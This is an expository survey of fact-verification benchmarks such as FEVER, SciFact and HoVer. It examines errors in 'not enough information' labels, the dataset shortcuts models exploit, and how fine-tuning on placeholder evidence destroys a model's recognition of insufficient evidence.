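After the FEVER competition, volunteers reviewed 618 claims. Thorne and colleagues report that 87 claims labeled NEI should have been labeled supported or refuted, while only three claims had a wrong label of supported or refuted. Part of this imbalance comes from the method, because the volunteers were looking at newly found sentences. A new sentence can easily supply the evidence that an NEI claim lacked, but it seldom casts doubt on a label of supported or refuted.

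Some NEI labels are wrong even for the evidence that accompanies them. *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) gives an example from e-FEVER, a version of FEVER with added explanations. A claim about "The Master of Nothing" is labeled NEI, but on inspection the evidence refutes it. Because of such cases, Soprano reports results with and without the NEI examples.

Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval*, re-examined 150 FEVER claims labeled NEI. Their system had found evidence on all 150 in web pages or in DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia. For over 70% of the claims, at least one of two human annotators judged the evidence sufficient for the system's verdict.

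This does not mean that 70% of FEVER's NEI labels are wrong, because Kolli and colleagues chose claims for which the system had found evidence. FEVER's labels also refer only to Wikipedia, so a claim that web pages refute can still be correctly labeled NEI. The annotators could see the system's verdict, which may have swayed them, and they disagreed on about 29% of the claims. The reported agreement figures imply that both annotators found the evidence sufficient for somewhat under half of the claims.

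Kolli and colleagues' pipeline reached 93% accuracy when it only had to separate supported from refuted claims, and 70% when NEI claims were included. They conclude that they were justified in leaving NEI claims out of their main comparisons, but a test without NEI claims cannot measure how often a model wrongly labels them as refuted.

Evidence that an annotator missed affects a verifier's score in some tests but not others. If the verifier searches Wikipedia and finds a refuting sentence that the annotator overlooked, the benchmark marks its correct refutation as an error. If the verifier receives a fixed passage without that sentence, the oversight doesn't affect its score. FEVER has no recorded evidence for claims labeled NotEnoughInfo (NEI), so an evaluator who wants fixed passages has to supply them.

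### Conversations and search queries

FEVER's claims are short factual sentences that annotators wrote for the purpose. Agreement is often lower on claims in more natural language.

*DialFact* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2021) contains 22,245 conversational replies, some written by people and some by language models, which workers judged against Wikipedia. On a sample of 1,200, agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha (on the same scale as kappa) was 0.68 for the human replies and 0.58 for the generated ones. Gupta and colleagues deliberately made the generated set hard by keeping the replies that most confused existing models. They found that workers confused refuted with NEI. Workers also sometimes missed refuting evidence and chose NEI, although the instructions told them to search Wikipedia.

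The best model in Gupta and colleagues' main comparison had the same difficulty. It did worst on NEI claims and confused them most often with refuted ones. Given the correct evidence, its accuracy was 69.2% with three labels and 80.6% when they merged refuted and NEI into "not supported". If they merged the labels after the model had given its verdicts, confusion between these two labels accounted for 11.4 of its 30.8 percentage points of error, more than a third.

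Some of that confusion may not be the model's fault. In one example, a speaker traces the origins of Japanese to "prehistoric times when many cultures spoke to one another". According to the evidence, little is known about the language's prehistory or when it first appeared in Japan. The human label is "refuted", and Gupta and colleagues present the case as one where every model failed at common-sense reasoning. Four of the six models, including the best one, answered NEI. If refutation requires evidence that the claim is false, NEI is the better label, because the claim could still be true when little is known about the language's origins.

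Claims themselves can also be ambiguous. *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021) describes an early version of the dataset now called AmbiFC. Workers turned about 10,900 yes-or-no questions from a search engine into claims and judged each claim against every section of a Wikipedia article. Two people read each section, and three more read it if either of the first two found evidence there.

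Kappa was only 0.36 overall, and 0.52 for article introductions, where relevant facts are denser. Annotators split between supported and neutral on 20,366 sections, between refuted and neutral on 10,778, and between supported and refuted on 6,248. About five in six of these disagreements involve neutral, much as in ChaosNLI. More sections were disputed between refuted and neutral than were labeled refuted in the final dataset (about 7,800).

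Annotators disagree partly because they had to search whole sections and sometimes missed the relevant sentence. But for 15% of the claims, one section supports the claim and another refutes it, often because the claim leaves out a place or time. For example, "The legal drinking age is 18" is true in the UK but not in the US. Because the claim doesn't name a country, one annotator can reasonably decide that a passage about the US refutes it, while another decides that the passage is irrelevant.

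### One correct label or several

Some researchers respond to disagreement by tightening the task until one label is correct. SNLI's shared scene and FEVER's rule about dual citizenship are examples. In AVeriTeC, Schlichtkrull and colleagues send a claim through a second round of evidence-gathering and checking when the first-round annotators disagree about its label. The final check adds the option "Claim Too Vague", for claims such as "Ohio is the best state", where it is unclear what "best" refers to.

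A single label makes scoring simple and every false refutation visible, but the evaluation leaves out the hardest cases. FEVER excludes 6.6% of the generated claims as too vague or ambiguous, and SNLI's standard test leaves out the 2% of pairs without a majority. A verifier in use will meet such claims, but its score doesn't measure how it handles them. A single label also hides how close the vote was, so a model that contradicts all five annotators is penalized as much as one that agrees with two of the five.

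Other researchers keep the disagreement in the labels. Jiang and de Marneffe compared a fourth label, "Complicated", with a scheme that allows several labels per item. Their model predicted "Complicated" less well than any other label, and that label does not show which verdicts were in dispute. Allowing several labels recovered more of the possible readings. However, an evaluator cannot use an item that accepts both refuted and NEI to detect a false refutation or a missed one. A dataset with many such items would therefore overstate the performance of a verifier that cannot distinguish the two labels.

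A full distribution of votes preserves more detail, but 100 labels per item are expensive, and disagreement can reflect carelessness as well as real ambiguity. Replacing labels with a sliding scale is even worse. Nighojkar and colleagues examined a dataset in which people rated SNLI pairs from "impossible" to "very likely". Ratings for neutral pairs covered the whole scale, with a cluster near zero, apparently because some people took zero to mean "not entailed". Two pairs that had each originally received four votes for neutral and one for contradiction scored 0.01 and 0.89. The dataset contains only averages, so a score near 0.5 can mean that both raters were undecided or that they chose opposite ends of the scale.

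*Dis2Dis* (Staliunaite and Vlachos, 2025) proposes explaining the ambiguity instead of predicting a disputed label. The task is to edit the claim so that it states one interpretation, which the evidence clearly supports. The drinking-age claim, for example, would be edited to specify the UK. This suits a reader who wants to know what is true, but it tests a different skill from choosing between refuted and NEI.

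A single label per item is the better basis for testing a model's choice between the two labels, provided that the evaluator also has the individual votes. Items on which nearly all annotators agreed under a stated rule show whether the model can separate the two labels at all. Items with a split vote belong in a separate group, where a verdict counts as wrong only if few or no annotators chose it.

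### How many model errors could be label errors

Each wrong label can create at most one apparent error. If a share e of all labels is wrong and a verifier disagrees with a share r of all labels, wrong labels account for at most e/r of the verifier's apparent errors.

FEVER's own check found four wrong labels in 227, so e was 1.8%, although with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be from 0.7% to 4.4%. The best system in the original FEVER paper gave the wrong label 49% of the time, so wrong labels could explain at most about 4% of its errors. Thorne and colleagues inspected 961 of its failures by hand, including some with the right label but the wrong evidence, and found 13 annotator errors, or 1.4%. Label noise hardly mattered for that system, but the same noise could account for about a third of the apparent errors of a verifier that disagrees with only 5% of the labels.

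The share can be larger for false refutations, because FEVER's errors seem to fall mostly on NEI. About a quarter of its claims are NEI, so if all the wrong labels were among them, about 7% of NEI labels would be wrong. The volunteers' review suggests that half of those mislabeled claims should be labeled "refuted". If a verifier with its own search answered "refuted" for 10% of NEI claims, up to a third of those answers could then be right. This worst-case estimate rests on a small sample, but an effect that large is enough to change the ranking of two good systems.

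These figures don't include defensible readings, such as an NEI verdict on the origins of Japanese. To separate these from real errors, an evaluator can have several people re-label a sample of items, using the same evidence and written rule as the verifier, but without seeing its verdict or the original label. The sample should include items on which the verdict and the original label agree as well as items on which they differ. If it includes only disputed items, the annotators will know that every item is in dispute, and the evaluator will miss label errors that hide the model's mistakes, finding only those that count against it.

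## How benchmarks produce their insufficient-evidence examples

Annotators mark the sentences that support or refute a claim. A "not enough information" (NEI) claim has no such sentences, so the benchmark's builders have to find or write a text for the model to read. The model may then learn to recognise how that text was found or written instead of judging whether the evidence is sufficient.

The crudest method is to use a placeholder as evidence, such as an empty field or the words "no evidence found". A model can label all of these examples correctly by spotting the placeholder, without reading the claim.

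### Sampled sentences in FEVER

Thorne and colleagues tried two ways to supply the missing text for FEVER's insufficient-evidence examples. One takes a random sentence from Wikipedia, and the other searches Wikipedia for the claim and takes a sentence from the top-ranked page. A random sentence is almost never about the claim's subject, so a model only has to detect that the topics differ. A sentence from the top-ranked page usually shares the topic, but it may have fewer words in common with the claim than real evidence does, and a model could use that difference to identify these examples.

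The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the better of their two models with each kind of training example.

| Test | Random sentence | Nearest page |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence supplied | 88.00 | 80.82 |
| Evidence retrieved, only the label scored | 50.37 | 52.09 |
| Evidence retrieved, label and evidence scored | 23.53 | 32.57 |

Random sampling looks 7 points better in the first row, where the supported and refuted claims had their reference evidence. The advantage disappears once the model has to work with retrieved sentences. A retriever returns text on the claim's subject even when none of it settles the claim, and the model trained on random sentences tended to call such text support or refutation. The gap is probably widest in the last row because a verdict of supported or refuted earns credit there only with the right evidence, while NEI needs only the right label. (With retrieved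 evidence, the simpler model did about equally well under both methods.)

Sampling is automatic, so a sentence from the nearest page can happen to support or refute the claim. *Investigating Zero- and Few-shot Generalization in Fact Verification* (Pan, Zhang and Kan, 2023) instead uses sentences from a retrieval system built for the FEVER competition. The FEVER accuracies reported in two papers may therefore be based on different "not enough info" (NEI) examples.

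### Cited abstracts in SciFact

SciFact's claim writers worked from citing sentences and did not see the cited article's abstract. Other annotators then compared each claim with that abstract. Wadden and colleagues report that these annotators found evidence in 63% of the abstracts, and the rest became NoInfo examples. The NoInfo abstracts are usually close to the claim's subject, and a person has judged each one, which is not true of FEVER's sampled sentences.

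Most of the NoInfo claims are probably true. The citing authors presumably had a reason to cite the article, and the support may be in its full text rather than its abstract. A model that relies on memorised knowledge would tend to answer "supported", so these examples are better for detecting wrong "supported" answers than wrong "refuted" ones.

Citing sentences rarely contradict the articles they cite, so SciFact needed another source of refuted claims. An expert in language processing wrote negations of existing claims, avoiding obvious negation words like "not".

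The label model of Wadden and colleagues reads selected sentences instead of whole abstracts. For supported and refuted claims, these are the sentences that annotators marked as evidence. For NoInfo claims, they are the sentences most similar in wording to the claim. A model may be able to tell the two selections apart even without the claim. A model given only the abstract's text got 53.3% of labels right, compared with 75.7% for the full model. Always answering "supports" would have scored only about 41%, though Wadden and colleagues call the 53.3% poor performance. The selected sentences therefore seem to contain some clue to the label, but the result does not show what it is.

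### Removing one link from a chain

Some claims take several facts to verify. *HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) contains about 26,000 claims whose evidence comes from up to four Wikipedia articles. One claim is that the racing driver Patrick Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion, a car introduced for model year 2006. The car he drove is in one article and its model year is in another. If a benchmark builder removes the second article, the first is still relevant but doesn't establish the whole claim.

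Qiu and colleagues used HoVer, which does not itself remove links from the chain of evidence, to build "missing-hop" examples that each lack one required fact. A model could identify these examples by counting the passages, or by detecting that a name or date in the claim appears nowhere in the evidence. Replacing the missing passage with an irrelevant one prevents the first shortcut but not the second.

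The builder should start from a supported claim, because a claim with one refuted part stays refuted. The builder also has to check that the missing fact does not appear in the remaining text.

HoVer's unsupported claims are no substitute, because Jiang and colleagues merged refuted and NEI into one label after annotators failed to separate them consistently.

### Claims from fact-checkers in AVeriTeC

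AVeriTeC uses claims from working fact-checkers, but annotators decide the verdicts. One annotator gathers questions and answers and gives a verdict, then a second gives another after seeing only those questions and answers. An NEI label therefore means that the first annotator's search did not settle the claim and that the second, reading the results, agreed.

When annotators find no answer to a question, they enter "No answer could be found". Based on the percentages that Schlichtkrull and colleagues give, the test set has about 80 such entries and 62 NEI claims, but they do not say how many of the entries belong to those claims. If most do, the phrase works much like a placeholder.

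The baseline system's F1 for NEI was 0.59 with the annotators' questions and answers but only 0.16 with retrieved evidence. The phrase does not occur in the retrieved evidence, because the system writes each question to fit a sentence it has already found. F1 for refuted claims fell only from 0.74 to 0.69. The larger drop for NEI would be expected if the model relied on the phrase, but retrieved text that merely looks relevant would also make NEI harder to recognise.

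### What the wording of a claim gives away

Benchmark builders can also start with the evidence and have people write a claim that it neither supports nor contradicts. For SNLI, for example, workers wrote captions that might be true of a photograph.

FEVER's writers started with a true claim and produced six kinds of variants. They paraphrased it, negated it, made it more general or more specific, and replaced an entity or relation with a similar or dissimilar one. Other annotators then labeled each claim, so the kind of variant did not determine the label. But a negated true claim will often be refuted, and a claim with an added detail will often be labeled "not enough information" (NEI) because Wikipedia does not mention the detail. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) repeated the procedure in Chinese for the 30,012 claims in *CFEVER*.

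People's writing habits can reveal the label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) describes classifiers that can often identify the relation between two sentences from the hypothesis alone. Negation suggests contradiction, and a clause stating a purpose suggests a neutral label. SNLI's example of a neutral caption, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", contains one. A photograph of running dogs does not show why they are running, so adding a purpose is an easy way to write a caption that might be true.

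*MedNLI Is Not Immune* (Herlihy and Rudinger, 2021) found similar habits among physicians who wrote sentences about clinical notes. Neutral sentences often mentioned a condition that causes or accompanies the patient's actual one. Contradictions often used explicit negation or said that the patient was in good health.

*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reports the same problem in FEVER. Refuted claims make up 20% of the training set, but 83% of the claims containing "did not", 88% of those containing "failed to" and 90% of those containing "yet to". Thorne and colleagues had noticed during trials that writers tended simply to add "not", so they changed the writing screen to highlight the word. The writers seem to have switched to other negative phrases. Later datasets whose writers were told to avoid "not", such as SciFact and CFEVER, therefore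 still need to be tested for cues.

The cues for NEI are weaker. The strongest that Schuster and colleagues found is the phrase "worked with". Training claims containing it are NEI 40% of the time, compared with 25% for all training claims. Three of the top ten cues are people's names, such as Will Ferrell, which do not occur in the development set. FEVER takes its training and development claims from different Wikipedia pages, so a model gains little from learning that claims about a particular person are often NEI.

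The next table compares models that see only the claim with models that also see evidence. The second FEVER row and the row without NEI come from *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020). The column for the most common label assumes FEVER's standard development set, where all labels are equally common.

| Dataset | Always the commonest label | Claim only | Claim and evidence |
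|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (Schuster and colleagues) | 33% | 61.7% | 69.7% |
| FEVER (*Elastic weight consolidation*) | 33% | 61.5% | 88.9% |
| FEVER without NEI | 50% | 79.1% | 92.2% |
| HoVer, two labels | 50% | 63.7% | 81.2% |
| SciFact | 41% | 44.5% | 75.7% |

In the first row, the two scores come from different models, so the 8-point gap does not measure the value of evidence alone. In the second row, both scores come from the same type of model, and the gap is 27 points. Some of that gap could still come from shortcuts in the text attached to NEI claims.

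Claim-only models might also succeed by using facts learned outside the benchmark. Schuster and colleagues tested this by training an older type of model with and without word representations learned from other text. It scored 57.3% with them and 54.1% without, so the wording of the claims seems to matter more than outside knowledge, at least for that model.

The claim-only model may have failed on SciFact because it had too few examples to learn the cues. SciFact's training set has only 809 claims, while FEVER's has about 145,000. Wadden and colleagues read the result as reassuring, but a low score is weaker evidence that a dataset lacks such cues than a high score is that it has them.

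### Making each side uninformative

Schuster and colleagues built a test set in which the claim alone does not help predict the label. For each original claim and its evidence, they wrote a second claim and evidence that state a contrary fact but have the same label. For "Tim Roth is an English actor", the second claim and its evidence both call him American. Combining each claim with the other's evidence gives two more pairs with the opposite label, so every claim is supported once and refuted once.

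A classifier based on the language model BERT scored 86.2% on FEVER's ordinary supported and refuted claims but 58.3% on the new ones, where guessing gives 50%. Much of the rewritten evidence is false, so some of the drop may come from the classifier relying on memorised knowledge instead of the evidence.

The test set leaves out NEI, on the grounds that such cases are easy to generate. They are easy to generate badly, as FEVER's random sentences show. But the same idea works with three labels. In this invented example, each row is a claim and each column is the evidence:

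| Claim | "The museum first opened its doors in 1931" | "The museum first opened its doors in 1938" | "The museum's founder passed away in 1931" | "The museum's founder passed away in 1938" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1931 | Supported | Refuted | NEI | NEI |
| The museum opened in 1938 | Refuted | Supported | NEI | NEI |
| The museum's founder died in 1931 | NEI | NEI | Supported | Refuted |
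| The museum's founder died in 1938 | NEI | NEI | Refuted | Supported |

Each claim and each piece of evidence appears in one supported pair, one refuted pair and two "not enough information" (NEI) pairs. A model that sees only the claim or only the evidence can do no better than always answer NEI, which scores 50%. Comparing only the years doesn't help either, because half the pairs are NEI whether or not the years match. The model has to check both what happened and when. A grid like this covers only simple facts, but its labels are easy to verify by hand.

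### Claims written by models

Language models can write claims much faster than people, but the claims may not fit the requested label. Pan and colleagues trained BART, an older text-generating model, on FEVER to write a claim that fits a given piece of evidence and a given label. Two experts judged 360 of the claims, 120 for each requested label, and found that about 30% had a different label from the one requested. The most common mistake was writing an NEI claim when asked for a refuted one, or the reverse. A claim that merely differs from the evidence is easier to write than one that contradicts it. About 5% of the claims were incomplete or unreadable.

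The generated claims were still useful for training. When neither model had seen examples from the target dataset, the one trained on generated claims did better than the one trained on FEVER in four out of five cases. After both models were trained on another 150 real examples, it did better in only two of the five. Pan and colleagues suspect that the wrong labels reduced its advantage.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase AVeriTeC's claims and added the paraphrases to the training data with the original claims' evidence. Macro-F1 fell from 0.49 to 0.46, mainly because the classifier confused refuted and NEI claims more often. One possible reason is that some paraphrases changed the claim enough to change its label.

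The 30% figure is weak evidence about the language models of late 2026, which follow instructions far better than BART. But when a test label is wrong, a model's correct answer is counted as an error, so people should check model-written test claims against the evidence before using them.

### Choosing a method and checking the result

The best method depends on what the examples are for:

| Purpose | Source of NEI examples |
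|---|---|
| Test whether a model separates refuted from NEI on a given text | A grid of claims and evidence, or near-miss passages that people have checked |
| Test a verifier that works with a retriever | The passages that this retriever returns for claims it cannot settle |
| Test claims with several parts | Supported claims with one required fact removed from the evidence |
| Estimate performance on real claims | Claims from fact-checkers, with verdicts based on the evidence supplied |
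| Check how software handles an empty search result | Placeholder evidence, scored separately |

The disadvantage of using real claims is that few are NEI. AVeriTeC's test set has only 62 NEI claims, so a measured recall of 50% has a margin of error of about 12 points.

A benchmark's builder should train one classifier on the claims alone and another on the evidence alone before trusting the dataset. If either clearly beats always predicting the most common label, the dataset contains a shortcut. The builder should also check the results for each label, since overall accuracy can hide a strong cue for a rare label.

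Simple counts can reveal other shortcuts. A benchmark's builder can check whether the labels differ in claim length, number of passages, word overlap between claim and evidence, or stock phrases about missing information. In HoVer's training data, 28% of claims that need two articles are unsupported, compared with 59% of those that need four. The four-article claims are also about two thirds longer, so a model could learn to label long claims as unsupported. If NEI evidence always comes from the start of an abstract, where authors usually give background, a model can also learn to predict NEI whenever the evidence is a background sentence.

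People should then read the NEI examples, or at least a large sample. Qiu and colleagues had two annotators examine 250 candidates made from SciFact, whose evidence was either passages that shared many words with the claim or sentences from cited abstracts. They rejected 10.8% as supported, refuted, ambiguous or invalid. Among 122 examples that kept the same claim or source document but changed the evidence, they rejected 3.3%. This check matters most for near-miss evidence, because the closer a passage comes to settling a claim, the more likely it is to actually settle it.

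Benchmark builders should keep all versions of a claim together in either the training data or the test data. They should also record how they made each example and withhold that record from the model. Qiu and colleagues recommend reporting a separate score for each method of making examples, because a model that recognises one kind of not-enough-information (NEI) example may fail on another.

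## How fine-tuning can destroy the recognition of insufficient evidence

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on labelled examples of a task. It usually raises a verifier's score on the dataset the examples came from. But if the NEI examples are of the wrong kind, fine-tuning can leave the verifier unable to recognise insufficient evidence, even in cases it handled well before.

Qiu and colleagues showed this with a procedure they call NEI-CAP. They built several versions of SciFact that differ in the text attached to the NEI claims, then trained a model on one version and tested it on all of them. The supported and refuted examples stayed comparable, so differences in the results come from the NEI evidence.

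| Type of NEI evidence | Text attached to the claim | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | An empty field or a fixed marker | The marker, or the lack of text |
| Random | Evidence for an unrelated claim | The topics differ |
| Position-biased | Indecisive sentences from predictable places in a document | Position or source |
| Near-miss | Text that a keyword search ranks highly but that does not settle the claim | Shared words look like support |
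| Cited but not decisive | Text from a document cited for the claim, without the sentences that settle it | A relevant source looks like sufficient evidence |
| Missing link | Evidence for a multi-step claim with one required fact removed | Partial evidence looks complete |

The missing-link examples come from HoVer and the other five types from SciFact. Each SciFact test set has 76 supported, 40 refuted and 61 NEI examples, and no claim appears in both the training and the test data.

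### Perfect on placeholders, zero on near-misses

Qiu and colleagues began with encoders, small language models that read the claim and evidence together and output a probability for each label. The table shows one encoder's F1 on NEI. The encoder is DeBERTa, and the scores are averaged over three training runs with different random seeds.

| Trained on | Placeholder test | Position-biased test | Random test | Near-miss test | Cited test |
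|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Position-biased | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 |
| Near-miss | 0.725 | 0.652 | 0.676 | 0.675 | 0.561 |
| Cited | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.508 | 0.578 |

They then repeated the placeholder training with five seeds each for the encoders DeBERTa, RoBERTa and SciBERT. In all fifteen runs, F1 for NEI was 1.000 on placeholders and 0.000 on the two harder test sets, near-miss and cited evidence, where the models never answered NEI.

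Qiu and colleagues also tested the models on 54 near-miss and cited examples that their annotators had confirmed were NEI and closely related to the claim. The table shows DeBERTa's verdicts on these examples as percentages.

| Trained on | NEI (correct) | Supported | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss | 69.1 | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Cited | 67.9 | 7.4 | 24.7 |
| Random | 21.6 | 57.4 | 21.0 |
| Placeholder | 0.0 | 87.0 | 13.0 |
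| Position-biased | 0.0 | 90.7 | 9.3 |

After placeholder training, most of the lost NEI cases were labeled supported rather than refuted. RoBERTa's errors split in almost the same way, while SciBERT's were more even (57.4% supported, 42.6% refuted). Near-miss text shares many words with the claim, and a model that no longer answers NEI may treat the overlap as agreement.

The preference for supported was slight, though. On these examples, placeholder-trained DeBERTa gave supported an average probability of 54.0%, refuted 44.8% and NEI 1.3%. The errors, which Qiu and colleagues call high-confidence, were high-confidence only in ruling out NEI. Because the average probabilities of the other two labels were close, a small change in the training data could turn many of the false supports into false refutations.

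Training DeBERTa on cited evidence instead of placeholders for NEI claims cut its false supports from 87.0% to 7.4% but raised its false refutations from 13.0% to 24.7%. RoBERTa's false refutations also rose, from 13.3% to 25.3%, while SciBERT's fell from 42.6% to 6.2%. A verifier can therefore recover most of its recall for NEI claims and still wrongly refute more of them than before.

### Short evidence as a shortcut

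DeBERTa trained on placeholders also reached an F1 of 0.947 on position-biased evidence, so it learned something broader than the placeholder itself. It probably learned to use the length of the evidence. Qiu and colleagues report averages that imply about 265 tokens (words or parts of words) of evidence for supported and refuted claims, 22 for position-biased NEI claims and 2 for placeholders, so a model that answers NEI whenever the evidence is short does well on both kinds of NEI claim.

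A further test set supports this explanation. It contains 114 passages of about 24 tokens each, taken from the same documents as the decisive evidence. Annotators confirmed that none of them settles its claim. DeBERTa trained on placeholders answered NEI for 89.8% of these passages, although it had recognised none of the longer hard examples. After the same training, RoBERTa answered NEI for 52.6% and SciBERT for 0%, so the three models seem to have learned different shortcuts.

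After position-biased training, all three models scored 100% on the short passages. But when Qiu and colleagues gave RoBERTa and SciBERT the evidence that settled the same claims, the two models chose the correct label less than 1% of the time. They had apparently learned to answer NEI to almost any short text, which makes them miss refutations rather than falsely mark claims as supported.

### Why the training loss permits this

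Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss. The loss on a single example is −log p(y | c, E), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label y given claim c and evidence E.

Suppose that all the NEI examples have placeholders and all the others have real text. Two rules then fit the data perfectly:

- Answer NEI if the evidence is a placeholder.
- Answer NEI if the evidence does not settle the claim.

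When fine-tuning data marks missing evidence with a fixed placeholder, a model can learn to label a claim "not enough information" either by judging that the evidence is insufficient or by detecting the placeholder. Both rules give the same verdict on every training example, so they have the same loss. Detecting the placeholder is much easier to learn because it is always the same. Test data with the same placeholders can't distinguish the rules either, so a model can get a perfect score without learning to recognize insufficient evidence.

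This explains why a new verifier might never learn to judge sufficiency. It does not yet explain why a model that already judges it fairly well would stop. For that, consider how each example changes the score that the model computes for NEI before converting its scores into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to that score is

- p(NEI) − 1 if the correct label is NEI, and
- p(NEI) if it is another label.

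Training moves the score in the opposite direction to the derivative, so each NEI example raises the score for similar evidence, and each supported or refuted example lowers it.

If the model gives a refuted claim an NEI probability of 0.6, the derivative of the loss with respect to the NEI score is 0.6, so training correctly lowers that score. If the data also contain a near-miss passage labeled NEI, and the model gives it the same probability, the derivative is −0.4 and training raises the score. The model can fit both examples only by using a difference between the two texts.

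When placeholders are the only NEI examples, no training example raises the NEI score for real text, and every example with real text lowers it. The same weights also process near-miss passages, so the score falls for these too. The model loses the ability to recognize insufficient evidence even though its training data contains no near-miss passages.

### Qwen before and after training

Qiu and colleagues tested whether this happens to a model that starts out competent. They first used the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct zero-shot, with instructions only. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Each training set had 831 examples (343 supported, 194 refuted and 294 NEI), and only the NEI evidence differed between sets. The results after training are averages over five seeds.

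| Qwen2.5-7B | NEI F1, placeholders | NEI F1, near-miss and cited | Recall on the 54 hard examples | Refuted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.847 | 0.793 | 0.963 | 0.532 |
| Trained on placeholders only | 1.000 | 0.054 | 0.011 | 0.645 |
| Trained on near-miss and cited | 0.920 | 0.834 | 0.900 | 0.784 |
| Trained on all five types | 0.955 | 0.817 | 0.856 | 0.795 |

Zero-shot, the model recognised 52 of the 54 hard examples. After placeholder training, it recognised about 3 in 270 attempts (54 examples for each of five seeds). Its F1 for refuted rose at the same time, as expected from the argument about the loss. Training lowers the NEI score on all real text, so the model stops mislabelling some refuted claims as NEI.

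Qiu and colleagues used development data containing all five types of NEI evidence to choose each model's checkpoint, the saved version that they tested, but the collapse still happened. Good development data can reveal the damage, but the model still has no near-miss examples to learn from if the training data lack them.

The zero-shot recall of 0.963 makes the model look better than it is, however, because all 54 examples are NEI and a program that always answered NEI would score 1.000. On the five main test sets, zero-shot Qwen answered NEI for 45.3% of the examples, although only 34.5% are NEI, and "refuted" for 9.3%, although 22.6% are refuted. Together with the F1 of 0.532, these shares imply that about 91% of its "refuted" answers were correct, but that it identified only about 38% of the refuted claims.

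Training on all five types made the verdicts match the label proportions almost exactly (43.0% supported, 22.7% refuted and 34.3% NEI). Precision and recall for refuted were then both about 80%. Recall on the hard set fell from 0.963 to 0.856, which would look like a loss if reported alone, but the share of missed refutations also fell, from about 62% to 20%. Because precision was lower, a "refuted" verdict from the trained model is less reliable than one from the zero-shot model.

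Another test presented each of 114 claims twice, once with evidence that settled it and once with evidence that did not. Zero-shot Qwen got both cases right in 53.5% of the pairs. The figure fell to 12.6% after placeholder training but rose to about 65% after either kind of mixed training. The paired result is better evidence of improvement than recall on the hard set, because a model cannot get both cases right by always answering NEI.

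### The same shortcut in SciFact's own files

It is easy to train on placeholders by accident. Kumar (2026), in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, fine-tuned three language models and an encoder on 1,008 SciFact examples, using the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence. NEI claims have no marked sentences, so all 243 NEI examples in the training data had an empty evidence field. Kumar calls this a flaw in SciFact, but SciFact supplies abstracts for these claims. The fields were empty because the training examples included only the marked sentences.

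All four models reached an NEI F1 of 100% on SciFact's test claims. Kumar then tested them on HealthVer, a dataset of health claims whose NEI examples have relevant but inconclusive evidence, and compared them with models trained on the same number of HealthVer examples. The table gives the NEI F1 on HealthVer, in per cent.

| Model | Trained on SciFact | Trained on HealthVer |
|---|---|---|
| BioLinkBERT (encoder) | 0.3 | 76.6 |
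| Phi-3-mini | 8.0 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.5 | 64.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1 | 62.7 |

Kumar argues that the shortcut, not the change of subject, must have caused the collapse, because models trained on HealthVer did much better on SciFact than models trained on SciFact did on HealthVer. Mistral's NEI F1 was 74.3% when trained on HealthVer and tested on SciFact. This argument is weak on its own, because the SciFact test also has empty evidence for NEI and is probably easier. GPT-4o, which had no training on either dataset, also scored higher on SciFact (82.3%) than on HealthVer (63.1%). Kumar's explanation is still probably right, because Qiu and colleagues found the same collapse without changing the dataset.

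The empty fields also distort comparisons between models. Kumar reports that fine-tuned Mistral beat GPT-4o on SciFact, with a macro-F1 of 88.4% against 85.6%. Mistral's whole advantage came from its perfect score on the empty NEI examples. It was level with GPT-4o on supported claims and 9 points behind on refuted ones (78.6% against 87.7%).

In one example, the claim is "Statins increase blood cholesterol" and the evidence field is empty. GPT-4o answered "refuted", presumably from memorised knowledge, while Mistral correctly answered "not enough information" (NEI). Kumar concludes that fine-tuning teaches models to attend to the evidence, but a model could answer this example correctly just by detecting that the evidence field is empty.

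### Rare labels and transfer between datasets

Fine-tuning can also suppress a label simply because it is rare. In PubHealth, a set of health claims, about 4% of the training examples are NEI. A model that never answers NEI can still be right about 96% of the time on these examples, so learning the label reduces the average loss very little. When Pan and colleagues trained RoBERTa on PubHealth, F1 was 91% for supported but 43% for NEI. On SciFact, the weak label was instead refuted, with an F1 of 18%, compared with 82% for NEI.

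When Pan and colleagues left NEI claims out of the experiment, the model they trained on SciFact had an F1 of 33.6% on FEVER. A program that gives every claim the same verdict scores 33.3% when the two labels are equally common, so the model had almost certainly stopped using one of them.

Transfer between FEVER and SciFact looks lopsided when all three labels are used. A model trained on FEVER had a macro-F1 of 56.2% on SciFact, slightly above the 54.3% of a model trained on SciFact itself. A model trained on SciFact scored 24.5% on FEVER, compared with 89.3% for one trained on FEVER. Most of FEVER's advantage comes from its size. When Pan and colleagues limited both training sets to 800 examples, the scores were 19.6% from FEVER to SciFact and 27.4% from SciFact to FEVER.

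NEI accounts for much of the difficulty. Without the NEI label, the FEVER-trained model's score on SciFact rose from 56.2% to 87.4%. Some of that rise comes from having only two labels to choose between, but Pan and colleagues also found that the models struggled to separate refuted claims from NEI on SciFact. With all three labels, further training on 50 SciFact examples per label raised the FEVER-trained model's score to 76.4%, while a model trained on those 150 examples alone reached 33.4%.

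These results come from a small encoder from 2019, but newer systems also transfer poorly. Usmanova and colleagues found that the system with the best macro-F1 on SciFact (0.70) scored 0.31 on ClimateCheck, which matches social-media posts about climate to scientific abstracts. Their systems also had to retrieve the evidence, so not all of that drop comes from the verifier.

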